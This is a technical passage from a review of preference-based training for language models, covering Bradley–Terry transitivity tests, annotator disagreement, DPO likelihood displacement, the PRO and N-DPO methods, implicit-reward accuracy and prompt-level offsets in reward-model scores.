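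These rates do not by themselves contradict the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a judge follows the model and prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 84.5% of the time. With one independent label per pair, 15.2% of such triples would form a cycle. For three equally good responses the rate would be 25%, the highest the model allows. Without further assumptions about the rewards, single labels on many triples could therefore contradict the model only if more than 25% of the triples formed cycles. If a judge always gave the same answer for the same pair, even one cycle would rule out a single ranking, but establishing that the judge is this consistent requires repeated labels.

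Developers could instead fit a reward model across many prompts and check how well it predicts new labels. If it predicts them poorly, the judges might not follow the Bradley–Terry model, or the network might have failed to represent the rewards.

### Transitivity tests with repeated comparisons

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, collected the repeated comparisons that such a test needs. Seven open-weight models repeatedly compared all 1,225 pairs from a set of 50 items, with four wordings and both orders. The four tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit.

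They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Every model that applies a common increasing link function to reward differences satisfies this condition, including the Bradley–Terry model, so a failure would rule out all of them. Passing would not confirm Bradley–Terry's logistic formula. For example, the data would pass if A beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 70% of the time and A beat C 80% of the time, but the logistic formula predicts about 84% for A over C.

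Chawla and colleagues found significant violations for every model and task, even when they held wording and order fixed. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 5.7% of all triples of cities violated the condition, as did 13.8% of those that included Denver, whose size the model judged inconsistently. Such errors look more like gaps in knowledge than a conflict of values.

They propose that a model's choices mix several rankings, each internally consistent. A mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and the car dilemmas and little or no gain on jokes and cities. But in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture reduced to a single ranking even though the transitivity test had found violations, so something other than a mixture must explain those cases.

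One possible explanation is noise that varies between items, as in the variance-aware model of Fang and colleagues. Suppose three responses have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first beats the second 92% of the time but beats the third only 74% of the time, which violates the condition even though the mean rewards give a single ranking. This kind of noise cannot produce a cycle of majority preferences, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. However, Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B, which usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

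Order bias inflates some measures of inconsistency. Blumer and colleagues calculated the smallest share of a judge's choices that must contradict any single ranking. For names, this share was 7% after a majority vote over all the wordings, and between 10% and 28% for nearly all the individual wordings. If order decides a pair, the judge's choice changes when the order is reversed, so any ranking contradicts one of the two choices. A judge who let order decide 40% of pairs would therefore contradict any ranking in at least 20% of comparisons, even if the underlying rewards fitted the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

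In these studies, models choose between short items or answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes cycles in people's preferences to different qualities dominating different comparisons. For example, someone might prefer A to B for accuracy and B to C for clarity, but C to A for brevity.

### Disagreement and ties

The human annotators of Bansal and colleagues agreed on about 70% of same-instruction comparisons. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, three model judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% fits at least three quite different situations:

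| Situation | Chance that two people agree | Chance that one person repeats a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In every pair, everyone chooses the better response 82% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| 40% of pairs have an obvious winner and the rest are coin flips | 70% | 70% |
| In every pair, 82% of people always choose one response and 18% always choose the other | 70% | 100% |

In the first situation, every pair has a reward difference of 1.49. In the second, some differences are zero and the others are too large to measure. In the third, which the theory of mixed annotators covers, no single reward describes everyone. Asking the same person twice would distinguish the third situation from the other two, and collecting many labels for each pair would distinguish the first from the second.

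Chawla and colleagues' mixture model divides the human choices in their car-dilemma data into three rankings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The ranking with the largest weight favours children and pregnant women, while the second favours doctors and executives over them. A single reward fitted to all the choices would average over these opposing views. Because the dilemmas bring out moral conflict, the weights are a poor guide to how often people disagree about the quality of ordinary chatbot answers.

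Forced choices create a further problem if people would rather declare a tie. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a judge picks at random with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model, so that a response wins with probability

α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(d)

If people pick at random in a fraction α = 0.2 of comparisons, a true difference of 2 gives a winning frequency of 80.5%, from which an ordinary Bradley–Terry analysis would estimate a difference of 1.42. For a true difference of 4, the estimate would be 2.05. The estimates still rank the responses correctly, but the differences between A and B and between B and C no longer sum to the difference between A and C. A constant α is a special case of an unknown link function. If people pick at random more often on difficult prompts, random choice becomes another source of prompt-dependent scale.

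### Human experiments on the assumed choice model

The reward one infers from a label depends on the rule one thinks produced it. The clearest human experiments on this point used control problems rather than text, with a vehicle moving around a grid. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a point or two. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

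They compared two choice models, both of which use the logistic function. In the first, people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards earned during each stretch. In the second, they compare regret, the amount by which each stretch falls short of the best possible play. For a game without chance events,

regret = V(start) − ( partial return + V(end) )

where V is the best total reward still available from a position. Suppose that each move costs 1, and that one path takes two steps towards the destination while another takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts even odds. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the second model predicts that people choose the better path 98% of the time. Anyone who analysed such choices with the first model would wrongly conclude that the moves towards the destination earned more points in themselves.

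Regret predicted the human choices better than partial return did. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made, so both models left most of the variation unexplained.

The choice model also affected the inferred reward. Knox and colleagues fitted rewards to the same human labels under the regret and partial-return models, then computed the best driving policy for each fitted reward. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model's policies still earned slightly more on average. Knox and colleagues had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, and without those data its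 policy did worse than random driving.

Part of the difference comes from identifiability. Adding a constant to the reward for every move leaves partial-return preferences between equally long stretches unchanged, but it can reverse the best policy. If the vehicle gained a point for each move instead of losing one, its best policy would be to keep driving and avoid the destination. Regret changes when the best policy changes, so regret-based labels can differ between the two reward functions.

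*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports follow-up experiments that tried to change how people chose while keeping the game's rewards fixed. When the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, people's choices moved towards the corresponding model (39 to 43 people per group). Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked (ten people per group), but the effect of regret training did not carry over to a new game.

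Changing only the question had a weaker effect. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly move choices towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, neither new question significantly moved choices towards its intended model, though one moved them towards a model it was not meant to encourage.

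When people followed a preference model more closely, the inferred reward did not always improve. People trained to use partial return did follow that model more closely, but the rewards fitted to their labels led to worse driving than rewards fitted to untrained people's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

The two models predict the same choices when people compare single complete responses to the same prompt. The regret of response y is then V(x) − r(x,y), where V(x) is the reward of the best possible response to prompt x. V(x) is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels in the comparison. The models can disagree when people compare unfinished conversations, because a judge may count only the quality of the turns so far or also how well each conversation could end.

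## Observations of trained models: likelihoods and implicit-reward accuracy

The proofs describe the policy that minimises a loss on unlimited data. A real model is usually trained on a limited dataset with one label per pair, and training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Researchers have studied such models by tracking the probabilities of the dataset's responses during training and checking whether the implicit reward ranks new pairs correctly.

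### How far likelihoods fall

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes an extreme case in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs of dialogue responses for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The table gives average log-probabilities of whole responses.

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
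| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Both responses became less likely, but the rejected one fell faster, so the implicit reward difference kept growing. At β = 0.1, it would have grown by 11.7 on average between the first and last rows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge comparing two responses whose rewards differ by 11.7 would choose the worse one about once in 120,000 comparisons, which is far more certainty than one label can support.

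Finite data, optimisation and identification each contribute to this result. With one label per pair, the best fit is an infinite gap. More labels would usually correct that: if A truly beats B two times in three, ten independent labels would all favour A only 1.7% of the time. Optimisation determines how far the gap grows towards infinity, so stopping at epoch 100 would have left a much smaller gap. Neither more labels nor earlier stopping would determine which responses gain the lost probability, because the loss depends only on the gap and the data do not constrain responses that were never compared.

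The fall in the preferred response's probability has little direct effect on what the model produces. A log-probability of −247 is a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the model would almost never have written that exact text anyway. Users would notice only changes in the other responses, which these averages do not measure.

### Loss curvature and the reference probabilities

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, compared two losses on a task of summarising forum posts. They used a T5 model with 770 million parameters. If z is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the losses are

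logistic: log( 1 + exp(−βz) )
squared: ( βz − 1 )²

These are the DPO and IPO losses when the log-ratios are measured against the reference model. Agarwal and colleagues also used each loss without the reference probabilities, so that z was the difference in log-probability. A Gemini model compared the resulting summaries with those of the starting model.

The logistic-loss (DPO) runs improved until about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss (IPO) runs improved at a similar rate and stayed good. The log-probabilities of both responses fell mildly under the squared loss and steeply under the logistic loss. In the last batch of training, the average z was 73.2 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO.

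Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by curvature, the second derivative of the loss. Measured with respect to βz, the squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logistic loss has a curvature of σ(βz) · σ(−βz), which is 0.00066 at β = 0.1 and z = 73.2. On such a flat part of the loss, a large error in z costs almost nothing. Their theorem bounds the average KL divergence from the policy that best fits the preferences to the trained policy by

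√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) · Cε/c

ε is the trained policy's excess loss, c is the curvature, and R limits the size of z. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which squared reward errors on the best policy's responses can exceed those on the dataset's responses. Low curvature, wide gaps and poor coverage all weaken the guarantee.

The experimental results are in the direction the theorem predicts, but they do not test the size of its bound. At R = 73.2, e^R is about 10³², so the bound on DPO's error is far too loose to be informative. Agarwal and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed, so they did not test the role of coverage.

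The squared loss prevents the collapse because it has a finite target, although the method sets that target, not the labels.

Dropping the reference probabilities made the summaries slightly but consistently worse under the squared loss. Under the logistic loss, the version without them was slightly better early on and clearly worse after about 5,000 steps, by which time both had collapsed. Removing the reference model changes the target policy, although the data still identify the same reward differences. In the example with responses A, B and C, a logistic loss without the reference model would make A twice as likely as B, whereas the correct ratio is 10 to 3.

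### Where the probability goes

The term "likelihood displacement" comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2025), which studied where the preferred response's lost probability goes. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They report that its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

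They trace such failures to pairs whose preferred and rejected responses are too similar. To illustrate, suppose a toy model answers an unsafe request with "No", "Never" or "Yes", with probabilities proportional to e⁻ʰ, e⁻²ʰ and e²ʰ, where h is a single adjustable number. Raising h favours "Yes", and lowering it favours the refusals, especially "Never".

| Stage | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
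| Before training (h = −0.5) | 0.348 | 0.574 | 0.078 |
| After training to prefer "No" to "Never" (h = 1) | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.936 |
| After training to prefer "No" to "Yes" (h = −1) | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.013 |

Both forms of training raise the log-ratio of the preferred answer, "No", to the rejected one by 1.5, so they reach the same DPO loss. "No" becomes less likely in both. When the rejected answer is "Never", the model can separate the two refusals only by moving towards "Yes", and it becomes unsafe. When the rejected answer is "Yes", "No" loses probability to another refusal, and the model becomes safer. A fall in the preferred answer's probability alone therefore does not show that training has done harm.

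A large network can separate two similar responses in many more ways, but the DPO loss does not restrict it to those that leave the probabilities of other responses unchanged. Probability can also move to outputs that are already likely under the model, a pattern that *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls squeezing.

Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score to find the pairs responsible. It compares the network's internal vector representations of the two responses. Removing pairs with high length-normalised scores prevented the loss of refusals. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), this filtering can work better than adding a supervised loss that keeps the preferred responses likely.

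Filtering removes comparisons with harmful side effects, but it does not add the missing information about other responses. It also discards information about the responses being compared. In the toy example, deleting the comparison of "No" with "Never" would make the model safer, but the data would no longer determine the reward difference between those two responses.

### PRO and the decomposed DPO loss

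Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, use the term "likelihood underdetermination" for the freedom to raise or lower both responses together. Their method, PRO, starts from a way of splitting the DPO loss into two parts. For one pair with implicit reward difference d, where the first response wins with probability p, the average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = −(p − ½) · d + ½ ( −log σ(d) − log σ(−d) )

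The equality holds because log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = d. The term −(p − ½) · d pushes the model towards the more popular response. The remaining term does not depend on the label and is smallest at d = 0, so it pulls d towards zero.

Averaged over all pairs, the part that depends on labels becomes −β times the average of s(y) · log π(y|x), where s(y) is the frequency with which y beats a randomly drawn response, minus one half. Guo and colleagues can therefore replace s(y) with a thumbs-up label or a numerical score, which lets PRO use pointwise feedback too.

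The restraining part needs no labels, so it can cover every possible response, but ordinary DPO computes it only for the labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues prove that if the version that covers every response has an optimum, this optimum multiplies the reference probability of every unobserved response by the same constant. The multiplier is higher than this constant for responses with positive scores and lower for those with negative scores.

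They attribute the underdetermination to DPO's incomplete restraining term. The other term contains log π(y|x), but it doesn't determine the overall level of the labelled responses' log-probabilities either. The scores average zero over the dataset, so adding the same amount to every labelled response's log-probability leaves that term unchanged. Only the added comparisons with unlabelled responses, which the loss treats as ties, determine the level.

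Comparing every possible response is impractical, so PRO combines the unobserved ones into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. For preference pairs, one version of the method, PRO-P, is equivalent to DPO with added ties between each labelled response and the hyper response. A parameter η between zero and one sets the weight on the labelled responses.

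In the example where A beats B two times in three and C never appears, C is the hyper response. Solving for the minimum at β = 1, with A and B equally common in the data, gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | A–B implicit reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.693 |
| PRO-P, η = 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.243 | 0.191 | 0.335 |
| PRO-P, η close to 1 | 0.632 | 0.190 | 0.179 | 0.693 |

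PRO-P rules out the policy that produces C with 87% probability, but it does not find the optimal probability of C, because it treats C as tied with both A and B when A is better than C. At η = 0.5, the assumed ties also halve the A–B reward difference, which the comparisons had identified correctly.

With real text, each labelled response has a probability like 10⁻¹⁰⁷, so the hyper response has almost all the probability under both the trained and reference models. Its implicit reward is therefore almost zero, and treating a labelled response as tied with it pulls that response's implicit reward towards zero. This works much like the anchors in the image methods and limits how far a preferred response's probability can fall. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not control how probability is divided among the unobserved responses. Moving probability from unobserved refusals to unobserved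 harmful answers would leave the PRO loss unchanged.

Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses during training. They also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.1. With DPO, its responses became much longer and its win rate fell, while with PRO both stayed steady. But length is an imperfect sign of underdetermination. KTO does not rely on contrasts within pairs, yet its average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 and its win rate also fell.

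On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, PRO-P's gains over DPO varied by task. With the best β for each method, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score was 20.2% for PRO-P and 18.4% for DPO. On IFEval, PRO-P scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%. On ARC, a set of science questions, DPO scored slightly higher than PRO-P, 61.8% to 61.3%.

### N-DPO and the probability of the observed pair

N-DPO, the method in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, adds a penalty on changes in the total probability of the two observed responses. In its basic form, the penalty is

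λ · ( log( ( π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x) ) / ( π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) )²

where λ sets its strength. The paper attributes likelihood displacement to a lack of normalisation in the implicit reward. Its illustration has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a single comparison between the first two. If training lowers the likelihoods of both compared responses, the partition function drops below one, and dividing by it raises the probability of the third.

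This explanation does not fit a language model. A softmax output layer makes the probabilities sum to one at every step, as the paper notes when it introduces the penalty. If the two compared responses lose 0.1 of probability in total, the third gains 0.1. The constraint that sets the level of the implicit rewards also holds for every policy, including one with severe displacement. Normalisation is therefore never lost, and the penalty instead adds the assumption that the pair should keep its share of the probability. In the example with A, B and C, this assumption leads to the same policy as the penalty of Fisch and colleagues. Under that policy, C stays at its reference probability, which is above the optimal one.

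For long responses, N-DPO replaces each probability with its length-normalised version, π(y|x)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens. These values do not sum to one over all responses, and keeping the pair's total constant does not keep its actual probability constant. Suppose both responses have 100 tokens and a length-normalised probability of 0.3. If the winner's value rises to 0.4 and the loser's falls to 0.2, the total stays at 0.6 and the penalty is zero, but the pair's actual probability has grown more than a trillionfold. In practice, the penalty discourages large changes in the sum of the two responses' typical token probabilities.

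N-DPO improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 25.0% after N-DPO and 21.7% after DPO, a relative gain of 15%, although the paper's abstract claims more than 20%. Its average score across seven tests of knowledge and common sense rose by 3.0 points after N-DPO and fell by 3.3 after DPO.

N-DPO also normalises for length inside the DPO loss, and tuning selected a learning rate about three times as high as DPO's, so not all of this gain comes from the penalty. In an ablation, removing only the penalty lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.9 points on Llama, 1.9 on Mistral and 0.7 on OLMo. Scores should be compared only within the ablation, because they differ from the main results (N-DPO scores 29.4% on Llama in the ablation and 25.0% in the main results).

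The paper also reports that in Llama after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios to the reference model between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was often around −10. A single token at −10 makes the response about 22,000 times less likely, so a few outlier tokens can cause much of the fall in a preferred response's likelihood. This may explain how generated text improves while that likelihood drops.

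Unlikely tokens can produce such outliers because the gradient of log π is ∇π/π, which becomes large when π is small. On Llama, N-DPO's penalty reduced the extreme values while leaving the overall distribution much the same. This explanation fits the other models less well. On Mistral, the outliers' average log-ratio fell from −4.1 with DPO to −6.0 with N-DPO, and the lowest value fell from −22.6 to −40.3. Yet Mistral's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 23.7% to 25.5%, so N-DPO can improve a model without reducing its outliers. Mistral's most common outliers were ordinary tokens such as full stops, line breaks and "the".

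### Accuracy on new pairs

A model can lower the likelihood of preferred responses and still rank responses correctly. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares how accurately DPO's implicit reward and explicit reward models rank responses. Across five settings that differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average than that of the explicit models, and 7% lower at worst.

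*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit and explicit reward models that can use the same data, loss function and initial language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit model applies a linear layer to the network's internal representation of a response, while an implicit model adds up the log-ratios of the response's tokens. The implicit models were often less accurate than the explicit ones, both when the distribution of tokens changed and on data like the training data.

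Explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same preference pairs have the same number of labels and the same gaps in coverage, so the difference in accuracy must come from how they generalise to new responses. In an extreme case, suppose training an implicit model changes only the output scores of the one-word answers "No" and "Yes". Normalisation then multiplies the probabilities of "Nope" and "Yeah" by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal and the model cannot rank them. An explicit model can rank them if it represents "Nope" much like "No" and "Yeah" much like "Yes".

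Razin and colleagues present evidence against the idea that implicit rewards fail on tasks where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one. The idea rests on the fact that the same model has to do both, but ranking does not require the ability to generate the better answer. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct proof from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ and lowers that of a wrong one from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. At β = 1, the proofs' implicit rewards are 4.6 and −2.3, which rank them correctly, although the model will almost never write the correct proof.

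The N-DPO experiments also measured implicit-reward accuracy. On Llama, N-DPO raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback, the training dataset. On two datasets the model had not trained on, accuracy rose from 68.2% to 75.0% for HelpSteer2 but fell from 59.6% to 58.7% for Anthropic's dialogues. Part of the improvement may come from the scoring, because the test used length-normalised rewards, which match N-DPO's training loss but not DPO's. Label noise also limits accuracy. If judges choose the better response 82% of the time, even the true reward agrees with only 82% of single labels.

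Accuracy depends only on the sign of each reward difference, not its size. In the N-DPO experiments on Llama, the average implicit reward difference fell from 3.30 to 3.05 as λ increased from 0.025 to 0.1, but accuracy stayed at about 79%. Testing the size would require several labels per pair, to compare the predicted winning frequency with the observed one.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a more demanding test of whether scores depend on the prompt. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each response, language models wrote a prompt that makes it the best choice, and two paraphrases of that prompt. A score that did not depend on the prompt would always rank the four responses in the same order, so it would pick the right response 25% of the time and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons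 right.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Score that ignores the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO implicit reward | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Best explicit reward model of similar size | 70.0% | 49.2% |

A model can rank two responses correctly under both of their prompts only if the double difference has the right sign. Even then, a general preference for one response can cause an error under one of the prompts. Length could create such a preference, because Zhou and Li sum the implicit reward over all tokens, and the responses written to be verbose are on average about twice as long as the terse ones. Averaging over tokens instead might give different rankings.

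The two Tulu models share a backbone but may not have had the same preference data or training settings, so the 7.3-point gap in pairwise accuracy is weaker evidence about implicit rewards than the comparison by Razin and colleagues. Explicit reward models also varied widely, from 50.0% to 70.0%. RMGAP tests whether a response's style suits a particular request, and the original training pairs may rarely have compared responses on that basis. A low score can therefore reflect missing comparisons in the training data as well as a failure to learn from those it contained.

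## Measurements of reward scores across prompts

Prompt-level offsets matter when developers use a reward model to filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. They do not affect the choice of the best response to a single prompt, or the accuracy tests discussed so far, which compare two responses to the same prompt.

In the earlier example with two prompts, the true rewards were 1.099 for A and 2.197 for B under x₁, and 0.693 for A and zero for B under x₂. The two responses with the highest true rewards are both to x₁, and their rewards average 1.65. The optimal policy's implicit rewards lack the normalisation terms, and the two responses that score highest on them are B under x₁ and A under x₂, whose true rewards average 1.45. Both scores rank A and B correctly within each prompt.

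A score can also be better at comparing prompts than at comparing the responses to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole pool, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Using the judge to pick the best of four responses achieved 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, partly because the judge gave both responses equal scores in 67% of pairs. In a test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this share from 21.1% to 61.2%.

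### Training with and without mean ratings

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, propose a protocol for measuring how well a reward model filters a pool of responses. Each response needs a score and a separate quality label. The protocol keeps the 30% of responses with the highest scores, averages their labels, and reports accuracy within prompts separately. Most of the experiments use HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4.

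To find out whether prompt-level information improves filtering, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each. Let a response's error be its score minus its rating. The average squared error for a prompt then splits into two parts:

(variance of the errors) + (mean score − mean rating)²

If two responses to the same prompt have ratings of 3 and 1 and reward scores of 5 and 3, both errors are 2. The variance of the errors is therefore zero, and their squared mean is 4. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes only the squared mean.

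One version of the model used both parts of the loss. Another used only the first part, which, like the Bradley–Terry loss, leaves the offset undetermined. A control used both parts but took the mean rating from a different prompt. All three had the same base model, data order and training settings, with five random seeds each. The table gives results on 1,123 held-out prompts for models with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters.

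| Mean ratings in training | Helpfulness of kept set, 1.7B | Accuracy within prompts, 1.7B | Helpfulness of kept set, 0.6B | Accuracy within prompts, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| From other prompts | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7B, using correct means raised the helpfulness of the kept set by 0.118 compared with using no means (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160), and the difference was positive for every seed. Random selection would have given a helpfulness of 2.850 and selection by the ratings 3.808, so correct means raised the share of the possible improvement over random selection from 39% to 52%. The version without means was slightly more accurate within prompts at both sizes, so a developer who chose between the two on pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse filter.

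Correct means also helped when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset whose ratings differ very little between prompts on average. With correct means, the kept set at 1.7B was 0.060 points better than without means and 0.180 points better than after Bradley–Terry training. Means can help on such data because a pair's mean rating depends on the responses as well as the prompt. A pair rated 4 and 4 has the same rating difference as a pair rated 1 and 1, and only the means distinguish the good pair from the bad one. However, correct means also improved accuracy within prompts, from 65.0% to 68.1%, so better comparisons across prompts may not explain the whole gain.

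### Subtracting the prompt mean

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski adjusted the scores of six published reward models without changing the models themselves. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters; three were trained on preference pairs and three on pointwise ratings. For each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, they generated twelve reference responses with two small language models and subtracted the average score of these responses from each candidate's score. This removes any prompt-level offset, because the offset shifts the candidates and the reference responses equally. The ranking of candidates within each prompt stays the same.

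Removing the offsets lowered the helpfulness of the kept set for all six models, by between 0.066 and 0.333 points. If the offsets were arbitrary noise, removing them should have improved the selection. The largest drop was with Skywork-Reward-V2, where half of the kept responses changed. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced, which accounts for the drop of 0.33.

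In a follow-up, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski separated the two sources of information. They split the prompts in half and kept 30% of each half, so the losses differ slightly from those above. Random selection gives a loss of 2.83.

| Reward model | Training labels | Full score | Score minus prompt mean | Prompt-level part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Pairs | 3.28 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
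| Skywork-Reward | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.21 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.05 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.08 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.32 | 3.23 | 3.14 |

For both Skywork models, the prompt-level part filtered better than the within-prompt part, although their training loss determined only the within-prompt part. In the main analysis, the subtraction lowered results by an average of 0.25 points for models trained on pairs and 0.11 for models trained on ratings. This comparison is not controlled because the models had different training data, which for ArmoRM and DPA included HelpSteer.

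Subtracting a mean also brings in the strengths and weaknesses of the models that wrote the reference responses. If those models do badly on a prompt that the candidates answer well, the subtraction raises the candidates' scores too much. Six reference responses from a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, gave smaller losses than six from either of the original models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski accept that no set of reference responses isolates the effect of the prompt, so the size of the loss does not measure how much useful information the offset holds. The results for the prompt-level part alone are stronger evidence that the offset holds some useful information.

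The effect was mostly in the same direction with other labels. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, the subtraction lowered the pass rate of kept responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, it lowered the recall of facts for five of the six, though one of those losses was too small to distinguish from zero. Two language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points on HelpSteer.

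The same subtraction can be appropriate for a different purpose, as when Lamparth and colleagues measure how strongly a reward depends on length. But filtering uses the level of the score, which the subtraction removes.

Scores can be informative but far from a common scale. A score threshold that kept 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Training for comparability has not obviously solved this. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on feedback from real conversations instead of preference pairs, and these models matched or beat conventional ones on standard benchmarks. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, the responses kept by the 8-billion-parameter version had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other models, and the subtraction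 lowered that average by 0.165 points.

### Where the prompt-level information comes from

The offsets of models trained on pairs are also predictable. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, took 4,000 prompts and sampled 32 responses to each from five language models. They scored the responses with three Bradley–Terry reward models and trained a linear predictor to estimate a language model's average score on a prompt from a numerical representation of the prompt alone. With one of the reward models, the predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variance on held-out prompts. It explained less within single categories, such as 19% to 34% for mathematics.

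Scores can be predictable without being correct. For example, an offset that lowered the score by one point on every long prompt would be easy to predict but useless for judging quality. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable language model, which worked better than choosing the best model for each category. But sending a prompt to a model this way only requires comparing models on that prompt. If all the predictors are trained on the same prompts, an offset adds the same amount to every model's predicted score and cannot affect which model is chosen. The result is therefore not evidence that scores are comparable across prompts.

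Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate about two explanations. Reward models are trained on many prompts with few responses each, so a single scale for all prompts may help them generalise. Alternatively, some responses, such as refusals, may score badly whatever the prompt, although the researchers note that a large number of refusals does not easily explain their results.

A small model shows how a single scale could arise. Suppose the score is

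w₁ · f(x,y) + w₂ · g(x)

where f measures how fully the response answers the request and g is the length of the prompt. The score difference between two responses to one prompt is w₁ · ( f(x,y₁) − f(x,y₂) ). Preference pairs therefore determine w₁ and contain no information about w₂, which keeps its initial value if nothing else in training changes it. When w₂ is near zero, scores are comparable across prompts, because the weight learned within prompts also applies between them. A prompt whose responses all answer the request fully gets a high average score. When w₂ is not near zero, long prompts get an arbitrary bonus or penalty.

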